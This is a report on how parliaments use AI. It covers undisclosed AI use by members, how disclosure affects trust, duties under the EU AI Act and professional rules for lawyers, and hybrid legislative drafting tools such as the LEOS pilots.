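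Rey (2026) reports in *From Shadow to Institutional AI* that the National Assembly of Mauritius adopted a governance framework before it deployed any AI, and then built a portal that runs on its own parliamentary data. This shows that a parliament can put safeguards first, but not that members would have refused the portal without the framework.

### Shadow AI

Shadow AI is the use of personal or unapproved AI tools and accounts by members and staff. The officials in Rome called it pervasive. Some members use parliamentary allowances to buy their own tools, which are not covered by any contract or data-processing rules that their institution has agreed.

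Tight deadlines and limited resources give people in politics strong incentives to use chatbots even where official guidelines exist, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* Suppose an adviser learns ten minutes before a committee meeting that a new amendment to the deposit bill affects student housing. The parliament's approved tool searches only statutes in force, so the adviser pastes the unpublished amendment into a personal chatbot account and gets a summary in seconds. The parliament has no log of the request and cannot label the result, and an outside company now holds a confidential text. Rey points out that a consumer chatbot also lacks access to a committee's records, so its answer about where a bill stands is a guess.

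Convenience was enough for this adviser, who needed none of the conditions in the prediction. The IPU suggests that widespread shadow AI can be a sign that official tools do not meet people's needs, and recommends offering trusted alternatives because bans tend to fail. One institution built a library of approved connections that let unofficial tools reach systems it has tested.

Better official tools would probably bring back the adviser, who only wanted a fast answer. They might not attract a member who is preparing an amendment against the party leadership's wishes and does not want officials to have a record of the prompts. The log makes an approved tool accountable, but it also gives that member a reason to avoid the tool, and stricter logging could push more work into private accounts. A parliament needs to know whether speed or secrecy is the more common motive before it decides how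 much to log and who may read the logs. An anonymous survey would be a better way to find out than monitoring members' internet traffic, because monitoring would give members another reason to hide their use of AI.

### What members and staff want, and what they do

Much less is known about the conditions that individual members and staff would set before accepting AI. The World e-Parliament Survey collects answers from institutions, and the fears that officials report to the IPU are mostly about work. Staff worry that AI will replace them, and managers have to push for adoption while calming those worries. The officials in Rome also worried that junior staff would no longer learn procedure by doing routine tasks. A full explanation of how a tool reached its output would not address these concerns.

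Training may increase the use of AI more than explanations do. Training greatly increased how often the Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT, and the officials in Rome thought education and culture mattered more than technology.

Some of the most effective safeguards are unpopular, as the trial of healthier meals showed. AI-Voyager's readers, by contrast, liked the citations but mostly didn't open them. A parliament that chose safeguards by how much staff liked them could easily adopt citations that go mostly unopened and leave out the step that makes people think first.

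The best evidence on what members do comes from Sweden. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written text in Swedish motions (members' proposals) and in written statements from the UK Parliament. For each language, they took 1,400 texts from before the chatbot era. A language model summarised each text, then wrote a new one from the summary. The program learned to distinguish the originals from the generated texts, and it can show which features of a text led to its classification.

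They then ran it on newer texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026) gives the results for Sweden:

| Parliamentary year | Motions written with AI assistance | Motions with at least one AI-assisted paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2023–2024 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2024–2025 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2025–2026 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The last figure amounts to around 300 motions, and not one of them disclosed that AI had helped.

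These percentages are imprecise. Suvanto and colleagues left out motions of under 2,000 characters, which removed more than half of the recent ones, so the results apply only to longer texts. The program wrongly flagged only one motion from 2021, but some of the 1.7% for 2022–2023 may also be false alarms, since Swedish members submit most motions in the autumn and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. The true share could also be higher, because the program was trained on texts written entirely by a model and may miss motions that a member wrote and a chatbot polished. It also cannot detect the use of AI for research.

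Chalmers also reports no significant difference between British and Swedish parliamentarians. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because written statements at Westminster normally come from ministers, whose officials help draft them, while Swedish motions come from ordinary members.

Realtid's *Politiker mörkar sin användning av AI* (2026), a news agency report whose title means "Politicians are covering up their use of AI", treats the silence as deliberate. It may have been in some cases, as it was for the councilman in Porto Alegre. But Sweden had no binding rule on disclosure when members wrote these motions, and many members may never have thought about disclosing their use. An assistant may also have used the chatbot without telling the member. The results therefore show that members and their staff will use AI without disclosing it, but not that members oppose transparency. Such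 use falls short of the IPU's guidance, which lists open communication about AI among a member's main responsibilities.

### What citizens object to

The prediction is most plausible for citizens, since they get none of the convenience directly. Suvanto and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, in which nearly half of the British respondents did not support parliamentarians using AI assistants. The result doesn't show what respondents would think if a member disclosed the use, explained the output or promised to check it. People who dislike the whole idea may not care about these safeguards.

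Chalmers cites a Swedish survey by the SOM Institute in which 88% of respondents were quite or very concerned that AI-generated false information could influence elections. This is a different worry from concern about the use of AI in parliament. Someone can fear fake videos of a party leader and still be happy for that leader's staff to summarise amendments with a chatbot.

Opinion polls of this kind measure a general attitude. To test whether safeguards change it, researchers have to show the same text to similar groups of people, include a safeguard for only one group, and compare their reactions. The best-known experiments of this type on disclosure come from outside politics.

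### When disclosure lowers trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Participants placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI for a task than in those that did not. In one experiment, students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by about 16%. Trust also fell for managers, analysts and investment funds, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, because people saw the use of AI as a departure from how someone in that role ought to work. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

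There is good reason to expect something similar in politics, because voters choose a representative partly for that person's judgement and may find AI even less fitting in a member than in an analyst. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in a 2025 interview that he often used ChatGPT, and *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025) reports a backlash. A backlash in the press does not measure trust, but other politicians will have noticed that his openness led to criticism.

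The effect may be a different size for politicians. Many voters judge a politician by party, and would forgive their own side for something they condemn in the other. Few voters read motions or explanatory notes, so most would never see a label. People may also get used to AI in politics, as many already have at work. On the other hand, politicians have opponents who gain from exposing undisclosed use, which professors usually do not. Disclosure therefore probably reduces trust in politicians too, but the 16% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much trust a member would lose.

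The finding about exposure suggests that members keep more trust in the end by disclosing their use of AI, but this depends on how likely they are to be caught. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a member by 10 points on a 100-point scale and exposure lowers it by 15. If p is the probability of exposure, silence lowers trust by 15p points on average, so a member who cares only about trust will keep quiet unless p is above two thirds. Suvanto and colleagues cite several studies in which human readers recognised AI-written text little better than by guessing, so p is low as long as nobody runs a detector.

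Detectors would raise the risk, but they could also lead to false accusations. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of texts would flag about 27 of 2,700 motions written without AI. Suvanto and colleagues note that such tools may be biased against people writing in a second language, including some members of parliament. A chamber could reasonably use a detector to estimate how common AI use is, as the Swedish study did, but not to punish an individual based on its result alone.

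Members who stay silent about using AI also damage trust in their colleagues. When a headline accuses politicians in general of covering up their use of AI, members who wrote every word themselves come under the same suspicion. This is a good argument for requiring everyone to disclose. Judging by Schilke and Reimann's evidence, people would still trust a member somewhat less after seeing a compulsory label, but honest members would no longer lose out to those who used AI just as much and said nothing.

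Depending on its details, a disclosure rule can still encourage people to hide how much they used AI. According to Rey, Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document. Nobody may cite a document declared fully automated as an official source, however sound it is. This restriction is meant to keep people involved, but it also gives an official with a good automated summary a reason to change a few words and declare a different colour.

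### If disclosure is right but costs trust

Supporters of disclosure should stop promising that it will make people trust parliament more, at least at first, because they can argue for it on other grounds. If a voter trusts a member partly because they believe the member wrote an explanatory note, and a chatbot wrote it, some of that trust is based on a mistake. Keeping quiet would maintain that trust only by leaving the mistake uncorrected. Colleagues who have to vote on the text also need disclosure to judge how closely to check it, whatever the public thinks.

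This argument does not justify every label. A voter who learns that a speech is "AI-assisted" may think a machine wrote it, when the software only corrected two commas. The voter then loses trust because the label was misleading. A parliament can avoid this by exempting spelling checks and replacing the label with a statement of what the software did. The evidence on wording suggests that trust would still fall, but voters would at least be reacting to how AI was actually used.

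A parliament that disclosed AI use only to members, who need the information most, would avoid the public reaction only until someone leaked the disclosure. It would then face the larger loss that follows exposure.

Parliaments could also measure the effect on their own voters. They could show people the same explanatory note without a label, with a label disclosing the use of AI, or with a label that also names the member who checked the text and will answer questions about it. If trust scores typically vary by about 25 points between people, 400 participants per version would be enough to detect a 5-point difference in most cases. The third version matters most because Schilke and Reimann's results concern people who disclosed that they had used AI, while a parliament can also offer voters a person they can question and vote out.

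## What laws, parliamentary rules and professional duties require

Few rules on AI apply to the member whose name is on a bill, and almost no rule now requires a parliament to name the person who checked an explanatory note. The AI Act applies directly in all EU member states. Two sets of international guidelines offer parliaments non-binding advice, and some parliaments have their own rules. Lawyers have professional duties wherever they work.

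| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Logging, information for users, a design that people can oversee | National authorities, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Competent overseers, logs kept for at least six months | National authorities, from December 2027 |
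| AI Act, Article 50 | Suppliers, and anyone who publishes AI text professionally | Machine-readable marks, and labels on unreviewed text about public matters | National authorities, or the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions, since August 2026 |
| The two parliamentary guidelines | Nobody, unless a parliament adopts them | Policies, audits, tests and human oversight | Each parliament for itself |
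| European Parliament rules of 2024 | Its staff, but not its members | Labels on AI-assisted work | The Parliament's administration |
| US House guardrails and policy of 2024 | House offices that use AI | Human oversight, testing, disclosure and training | The House's own administration |
| American Bar Association Opinion 512 | American lawyers, through the rules of each state | Understanding the tool, checking its output, supervising others | State courts and disciplinary bodies |
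| *Ayinde* ruling of 2025 | Lawyers in England and Wales | Checking AI research against authoritative sources | Courts and professional regulators |

### What the AI Act demands of high-risk systems

The Act reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, including when each use began and ended and who verified the result. The Commission's *Article 26* adds that organisations using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months.

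Six months would be short for legislation. The deposit bill might take a year to pass, and a court might not interpret clause 3 until several years later. Another problem, described in *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, is that logs usually cover inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do what. A log might show that the tool called clause 3 consistent with existing law and that the drafter accepted this a minute later, but not that the drafter thought a colleague had already checked section 12.

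The European Commission's *Article 13* requires suppliers to tell the organisations that use their systems what each system is for, how accurate it was in testing and what foreseeable circumstances could reduce that accuracy. Clerks with this information could ask whether the supplier had tested the tool on texts like theirs. Its requirements on explainability are weaker. Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but the supplier has to describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". The article does not require explanations to be faithful. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions about them. A landlord could not use this right to challenge the deposit cap, because a statute is not a decision about one landlord.

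Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission), suppliers must design systems that human overseers can understand, interpret, override and stop. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming it. Awareness is a modest goal, since warnings did little to protect people from the influence of biased writing assistants. Deadlines, checklists and staffing seem to matter more, but suppliers don't control them.

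The organisation that uses the system does control them. The Act requires such organisations to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (*Article 26*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). If "support" includes enough time, this would protect a researcher who has twenty minutes to check forty summaries. But an inspector would struggle to establish whether an organisation had complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. An organisation could plant errors and report the share its reviewers caught, but the Act sets no minimum.

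### Why courts are on the list and drafting offices are not

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In the copy on Springlex, the heading on justice and democratic processes covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers systems intended to influence an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. A system for drafting bills fits neither description. Software that advised members how to vote on the deposit bill would also fall outside the list, because a vote on a bill is not an election or a referendum.

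The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* nevertheless say that the Act classes some parliamentary uses of AI as high-risk. This is probably true only of uses that are high-risk in any organisation, such as software that ranks job applicants.

*Recital 61*, as reproduced by DATUREX, explains the listing of courts by citing the risks of bias, error and opacity, and the rights to an effective remedy and a fair trial. A court judgment can take away a particular tenant's home, whereas a draft bill affects nobody until a committee has examined it and the chamber has voted. The recital does not discuss parliaments, but this difference is the most likely reason they were left out. The reason is not fully convincing, because a bad clause can harm every tenant in the country, and the stages between draft and law protect people only if somebody uses them to look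 for mistakes.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of which AI systems for courts are high-risk and which are not. A system that drafts judgments is high-risk, even if it handles only small claims and works from templates. So is one that analyses the facts of a case and selects the relevant precedents, but a tool that only searches by keyword or area of law is not. Software that transcribes hearings is not high-risk either, although the Commission says this could change if it also summarised the key arguments for the judge. A drafting assistant for law clerks would therefore normally be high-risk, while one for a parliament's drafting lawyers would not, even if both ran on the same model.

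The Act also exempts some court systems because they do narrow or preparatory work. Software is exempt if it only improves the style of a judgment, or if it compares a finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the judge has not addressed. A system that only groups similar cases counts as preparatory. If it also suggests text for the decision, the Commission assesses both functions together, and the system is high-risk. By analogy, a tool that sorted 2,000 amendments into ten groups would probably have been exempt even if the Act had listed parliaments, although those groups can determine what a committee debates.

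### Which of these duties apply now

The high-risk duties for courts do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

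One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general wording into detailed technical specifications. The law presumes that a supplier who meets them has complied. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Suppliers still have to work out from the Act how much a system should log.

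The Italian Chamber of Deputies has voluntarily adopted the Act's high-risk standards for its own AI tools, as Article 95 encourages, although Annex III does not list parliamentary drafting. Members and clerks can therefore hold the administration to a specific list of duties. But a regulator cannot penalise the Chamber for missing a standard that the law does not impose on it, so any consequences have to come from the Chamber itself or from public criticism. Most of the technical standards are still unfinished, so the Chamber also has to decide for itself what counts as compliance.

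### The duty to disclose AI-written text

Article 50, on disclosure, has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers some parliamentary texts. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that anyone who uses AI professionally must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics and democratic processes. A parliament that put a chatbot's summary of the deposit bill on its website without review would have to label it.

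The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone is legally responsible for publishing it. Review means that a person with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance, so correcting the spelling is not enough. This definition is stricter than most instructions to "check" AI output.

Article 50 thus accepts responsibility in place of disclosure. This is reasonable for citizens, who mainly need to know that somebody competent takes responsibility for the summary. It helps other members less, because they want to know how closely to check a text. Under a rule like this, the councilman in Porto Alegre could have read ChatGPT's ordinance carefully and still kept its origin secret. It is also doubtful whether a bill or an amendment counts as text published to inform the public, since its purpose is to change the law.

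When parliamentary employees use AI under their institution's instructions, the institution is responsible under Article 50. Members take no such instructions, so a member who publishes an AI-written article about rents is probably responsible individually. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for the EU's institutions, including the European Parliament. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

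Suppliers have a separate duty to mark AI output in a form that software can detect. The duty took effect on 2 December for systems on the market before August 2026. Officials could use the marks to identify AI-written amendments without relying on members' honesty if the marks survived copying and editing, but ordinary rewriting may well remove them. The duty also does not cover AI that only assists with standard editing.

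### Two guides with the same title

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, published its 40 guidelines, written by 22 scholars and parliamentary officials from 16 countries, in July 2024. The IPU published a guide with the same title that December. Both are voluntary, and both mix specific requirements with general aspirations. A requirement is testable if an outsider could check whether a parliament had met it by asking for a document or a result.

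| Demand | Testable requirements | Aspirations |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Westminster Foundation: an independent audit body and regular reports on performance. IPU: identifying who is responsible for each phase of a system's life | Westminster Foundation: a "culture of accountability". IPU: alignment with democratic values |
| Explainability | IPU: standardised methods for explaining AI decisions, and documented risk assessments | Westminster Foundation: encouraging explainable AI |
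| Autonomy | IPU: measurable criteria for a system's behaviour, a testing plan, and a post or body that can withdraw the system | Westminster Foundation: human judgement "central to decision-making" |

The *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* from the Westminster Foundation come closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than the IPU's guidance, which is mainly about preparing for internal and external audits. Under the Westminster Foundation's guidelines, an independent audit body could question the people who run a system. But the relevant guideline does not specify who has to appear before the body or what happens after a critical report, so a parliament could set up the body, receive its criticism and change nothing.

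The Westminster Foundation's guide says less about explainability and acknowledges that explainable AI has technical limits. Another guideline calls for minimum accuracy levels, which a parliament could test once it chose a figure and a way to measure accuracy.

The two guides differ most on autonomy. The Westminster Foundation's guide covers it alongside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, and says parliamentary AI should supplement, not replace, high-level human thinking. It recommends clear roles for AI, training for lawmakers and human oversight, but reports no known examples of parliaments putting this guideline into practice. It also predicts that AI will replace some routine work in preparing legal texts, and does not present this as a threat to autonomy. This seems to understate the risk, because choices that look routine, such as how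 to define "state", can determine who benefits from a law.

The IPU treats autonomy more as a management task. Its guidance calls for a channel through which users can report problems with AI output, regular oversight reports and a prompt process for reviewing them. An auditor could check for all three. But the reports go to technical staff and managers, and the IPU addresses its ethical principles to senior managers and IT professionals. A parliament could therefore do all three without its members ever seeing a report. Sending the reports to a committee that includes the opposition would largely fix this.

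### Staff must label their work, but members need not

European Parliament staff have had an AI labelling duty since 2024, but Stanciuc reports that members have no such duty for their amendments, questions or speeches. A staff briefing on an amendment may therefore carry a label while the amendment itself, which could become law, does not.

In November 2026, the Parliament's administration was preparing new guidelines based on openness about AI, keeping sensitive files out of public tools, and checking work before it goes out. The need for them had grown as more people used AI. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* reports that about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the staff, were using AI every day by July. That month, several committee chairs complained about members and assistants relying on AI for legislative work.

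Guidelines may not be enough to bind members. The administration can instruct its staff, but members are elected and have no manager. The Parliament's rules of procedure govern their conduct in the chamber, and Stanciuc reports that a binding duty may therefore require a change to those rules, which would go through the constitutional affairs committee. The EU treaties require a majority of all members to adopt such rules, or 361 votes in a Parliament of 720. The resolution on AI of 12 November got 405 votes, but members may be less willing to vote for a duty that applies to themselves.

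That resolution also proposed adding a right to "algorithmic transparency" to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, The Brussels Times reports, which would give citizens clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions. Members supported this right although they did not have to label their own AI-written amendments.

The European Commission, which proposes most EU laws, has restricted how its officials use AI output. The Brussels Times' *Artificial intelligence* quotes staff rules that forbid officials to copy the output of a publicly available generative model directly into public documents, notably legally binding ones. This ban is formally stricter than a duty to label AI output, but it is hard to enforce. An official who changes a few words has arguably not copied the output directly, but may have thought no harder about the clause than one who did.

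In April 2024, the US Committee on House Administration issued guardrails for any AI technology used in the House, according to the Westminster Foundation's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments*. The guardrails cover human oversight, clear policies, testing, disclosure and training. A House-wide AI policy followed in September 2024. Because the House started with the tools rather than who uses them, its approach covers members' offices, which the European Parliament's labelling rule does not. The House can also decide which products its offices may use. It barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 over data security, then bought licences for it the next year.

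Controlling AI products reveals little about how people use them. In 2026, the House's drafting lawyers were still receiving unlabelled AI-written bills, more than two years after the guardrails listed disclosure. Chile's Chamber of Deputies instead requires documents to carry a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement. This rule would be more useful than the House's to a drafting lawyer who receives a bill, provided it covered members' drafts.

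### What lawyers already owe

Lawyers' professional duties apply to their use of AI even where no AI law does. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what the tool they use can and cannot do, though they need not become experts. They must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They may not leave work that requires professional judgement to AI alone. Managers must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them. The opinion also covers client confidentiality, honesty towards courts and fees.

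The opinion's approach to checking is more practical than telling lawyers to review everything. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts may not need to read them all if they have already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. Clerks who had tested a summarising tool on old amendments could rely on it in the same way.

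The association cannot discipline anyone for ignoring its opinion. Its model rules take effect through the versions each state adopts, which state courts and disciplinary bodies enforce. The risk of losing the right to practise still gives lawyers a stronger reason to check than parliamentary researchers have.

In England and Wales, the High Court set out similar duties in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025. The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check it against authoritative sources before relying on it. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. In a second case covered by the ruling, a solicitor had put forward authorities that his client had found with AI, many of which did not exist. The court found it extraordinary that he had relied on his client for legal research. It also held that guidance alone was not enough, and that heads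 of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to make lawyers follow it. Sanctions range from public criticism and costs orders to referral to a regulator and, in the worst cases, proceedings for contempt of court.

Both texts require the lawyer to establish that a citation is real and supports the argument, but neither requires the lawyer to explain why the software produced it. These duties make accountability and competence enforceable but require very little explainability.

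They also apply to only some of the people who draft legislation. The attorneys in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel have professional duties as lawyers, and they receive drafts from people they call clients, much as the solicitor in the second English case received research from his client. Most of the staffers who send those drafts have no comparable duty, because nobody needs a law licence to ask a chatbot for a bill. Rules on supervision do not cover these staffers either, since a congressional aide works for a member and not for the lawyer who has to repair the draft.

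## How drafting tools and procedures can meet the demands

Drafting software can check citations even when the staffer using it has no professional duty to do so. Researchers at the University of Bologna have built such tools with the European Commission, and the Italian Chamber of Deputies has been testing others. Most of these tools use hybrid AI, in which statistical models find similar texts and propose wording, while explicit rules handle questions with a definite answer, such as whether an Act is still in force.

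### What rules add to a statistical model

*A Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Methodology for Legal Analysis* (Palmirani, Sapienza and Ashley, 2024) lists five weaknesses of systems that learn from plain text alone. The hybrid design has a feature that corresponds to each weakness.

| Weakness | Example from the deposit bill | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The system loses the document's structure | It finds the cap in one clause and misses the exception in another | Markup that records where each provision stands and what it qualifies |
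| It ignores context | It returns a rule that applies in only one region | Labels for jurisdiction and conditions |
| Frequent patterns outweigh recent changes | It repeats a limit that parliament has repealed | A filter that removes repealed law |
| It treats a citation as mere characters | It processes the words "section 12" without the text of section 12 | A link through which software fetches the cited text |
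| It treats the law as fixed | It uses last year's wording of section 12 | A stored version for each period |

This description fits the systems of a few years ago better than current ones. A current language model with access to an official database can open section 12 and look up its date. But it may do this for one question and not the next, whereas an explicit rule runs every time and gives the same result. The case for explicit rules therefore depends increasingly on how easily a clerk can check that the step took place, rather than on what models cannot do.

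Some rules do not appear in any statute the model might retrieve. Palmirani and colleagues mention the hierarchy of legal sources and the powers a constitution grants to each institution. A lawyer has to identify these rules, and programmers have to add them by hand.

### How Akoma Ntoso marks a provision

Akoma Ntoso is the XML standard that most of these tools share. It puts labels around the parts of a legal text so that software can tell an article from a heading and a definition from an ordinary sentence. Suppose the older tenancy Act defines "furnished flat" in section 2(4), and parliament has already passed a law that will change this subsection on 1 July 2027. In simplified form, the markup could look like this:

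```xml
<eventRef eId="enacted" date="1999-01-01" type="generation"/>
<eventRef eId="changed" date="2027-07-01" type="amendment"/>

<temporalGroup eId="version_1">
  <timeInterval start="#enacted" end="#changed"/>
</temporalGroup>

<subsection eId="sec_2__subsec_4" period="#version_1">
  <num>(4)</num>
  <content>
    <p><def>Furnished flat</def> means <defBody>a flat let with the
    items listed in <ref href="#sec_9">section 9</ref></defBody>.</p>
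  </content>
</subsection>
```

The first two lines record when the subsection took effect and when it changes. The next three lines define the period between those dates, and the subsection refers to that period. The "ref" label turns the text "section 9" into a link, and the "def" and "defBody" labels separate the defined term from its meaning.

A program can now select the law for any date t by keeping each version for which

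start date ≤ t < end date

It returns the version above for 1 March 2027 and its successor for 1 January 2028. Other rules can check structure, for example that every link leads to an existing provision and that an amendment refers to a clause the bill contains. None of these rules can check whether the drafter has cited the right provision.

In a hybrid system that also writes text, one set of rules selects the provisions in force and passes them to the model, which proposes a clause. A second set then checks the references in that clause.

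The rules and dates need checking too. In *Final Report on Proof of Concept*, Palmirani and Vitali (2025) use the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, to explain their date filter and say it entered into force on 5 May 2016. It actually entered into force on 24 May 2016 and applied only from 25 May 2018. A drafter who wants to know what companies had to do in 2017 needs the date of application, so the markup has to store both dates. They also write that EU regulations have put the year before the number since 2009, but the order changed in 2015, and their own example, Regulation 406/2010, puts the number first. A program that enforced the 2009 rule would reject hundreds of correct citations.

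### The pilots in the Commission's drafting editor

The European Commission developed LEOS, an open-source web editor for legislation. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, LEOS covers the proposals for directives, regulations and decisions that the Commission sends to the Parliament and the Council. The pilots therefore concern officials who draft for an executive. Amendments that members write the night before a deadline may be a harder test.

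*Legal Drafting supported by AI* (Palmirani, Vitali and colleagues, 2024) describes early add-ons that suggest references and definitions in a panel beside the draft. The drafter can confirm a suggestion, discard it or drag it into the text. The software generates no text, because the researchers wanted to keep invented content out of lawmaking. Nothing enters the bill unless someone puts it there, which strongly protects the drafter's freedom to reject suggestions. The order of the suggestions can still steer a drafter in a hurry.

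The researchers converted about 15,000 EU regulations and directives from 2010 to 2021 into Akoma Ntoso. A drafter who remembers only part of a reference types what they know, such as "Directive 31", and adds subject terms from EuroVoc, the EU's thesaurus. Corazza (2025), in *NLP, AI and LLM WITH LEGALXML*, sets out the steps. The program extracts the number and year and looks for documents that match. It also accepts one wrong, missing or extra character in each, so "406" would match "416" and "46". It then turns the subject terms of the bill and of each candidate into lists of numbers, a and b, and ranks the candidates by how closely the lists point in the same direction:

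similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A drafter can understand this ranking without knowing how the lists were made. The suggested law has nearly the right number and a similar subject, and the program does use both to rank laws.

The measured results are modest. In the LEOS report of December 2025, Palmirani and colleagues tested whether the right energy law could be found from an incomplete reference. With one subject term, the right law came first in 20% of the tests and appeared among the first five in 40%. With two terms, these figures rose to 30% and 70%, and the right law was always among the first ten. Adding a third term did not improve the results. Every figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the test may have covered only about ten references. If so, the true rate for the 70% result could plausibly be between 35% and 93%.

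Even if the results are taken at face value, the first suggestion was wrong in 70% of the tests with two terms. A drafter who accepted it out of habit would usually cite a real law that was in force but irrelevant to the point, and software that looks for invented citations would miss the error.

To test the suggested definitions, the researchers used terms that EU legislation does not define, and junior legal researchers judged whether the tool's definitions of related terms helped. They judged them helpful in 62% of cases, or 72% excluding those where the tool returned nothing. Returning nothing is a fairly harmless failure, because the drafter knows to look elsewhere.

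Corazza, Sapienza and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid AI for Supporting the European Drafting Legislation*, also experimented with a topic search that compares a bill's subject with the titles and articles of existing laws. Drafters want this sort of help. Fitsilis and Mikros (2024), in *AI-based solutions for legislative drafting in the EU*, interviewed eleven Commission experts and asked each to choose five functions to build first. Six chose finding existing legislation relevant to a new act, and six chose linking an act's recitals (the numbered reasons at its start) to the articles they explain.

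The LEOS report gives accuracy figures for the recitals but not for the topic search. The researchers trained a model on EU digital laws, including the AI Act and the GDPR, and tested it on two cybersecurity laws. The model found 45% of the true links, and 51% of the links it proposed were correct. In a law with 100 true links, it would find 45 of them and propose about 43 false ones. Its scores for pairs with no connection were 99%, but nearly all pairs are of this kind, so those scores are a poor measure of its usefulness. The researchers were training a larger model to improve on these results.

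The report's method of storing links is more promising than its method of finding them. In its sample, Monica Palmirani links article 32 to recital 127, while her colleague Fabio Vitali links it to recital 133. The markup stores both links as interpretations, separate from the official text, with the name of the person behind each. Readers can see who vouches for a link and can ignore it.

The fourth pilot offers templates for reporting obligations, such as the Commission's duty to report to Parliament by a given date. It labels the report's deadline, author and recipient as the drafter fills them in. A missing deadline leaves an empty field, which is much easier to notice than an omission in a paragraph.

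### When the model writes the definition itself

Zilli, Corazza and colleagues, in *Multilingual Legislative Definitions Retrieval and Generation Using LLM and Agentic AI*, went a step further in 2025. Their system looks for an existing definition in EU or Italian law and writes a new one if it finds none that fits. It scores each existing definition by

S = S_d + 0.7 × S_s

where S_d measures similarity of meaning and S_s measures shared words. "Deposit" and "security payment" have no word in common, so S_s is zero, but S_d can still be high. The system takes the ten best matches, builds a timeline of every version of each, and removes those outside the dates and jurisdiction the user has chosen. A language model, Llama 3.3, then picks the definitions worth showing or uses the ten as examples for a new one.

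Legal experts rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, an AI system's new definitions of 73 terms that EU law does not define, and of their Italian equivalents. The EU definitions scored 3.97 for accuracy and 4.01 for completeness. The references in the EU definitions scored 2.16, and those in the Italian definitions scored 2.25. Many references were to the wrong field of law, to something as broad as an entire treaty, or to law no longer in force. The system sometimes cited repealed Italian law despite instructions to use only law in force.

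The experiment shows why rules are needed for both the model's input and its output. The date filter worked on the definitions given to the model, but nothing checked the references it produced. Zilli and colleagues suggest adding such a check, which would require the software to have the complete legislation of both jurisdictions. A current model would probably cite more reliably than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024, but the check would require very few resources in either case.

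Many of the functions drafters want involve no such risk. Fitsilis and Mikros collected 61, from spotting inconsistent definitions to comparing translations, and concluded that most can be built without a large language model.

### The tools of two parliaments

In 2024 the Italian Chamber of Deputies invited universities and research bodies to propose generative AI tools, and chose three of 28 projects. Anna Ascani, the Chamber's vice-president, described the prototypes in June 2025 (Taglialatela, 2025, *Le assemblee rappresentative nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*). Norma helps staff write complex documents, such as the report on the state of legislation. A second tool helps members write bills and amendments and avoid duplicating existing law. DepuChat answers citizens' questions about the Chamber's work.

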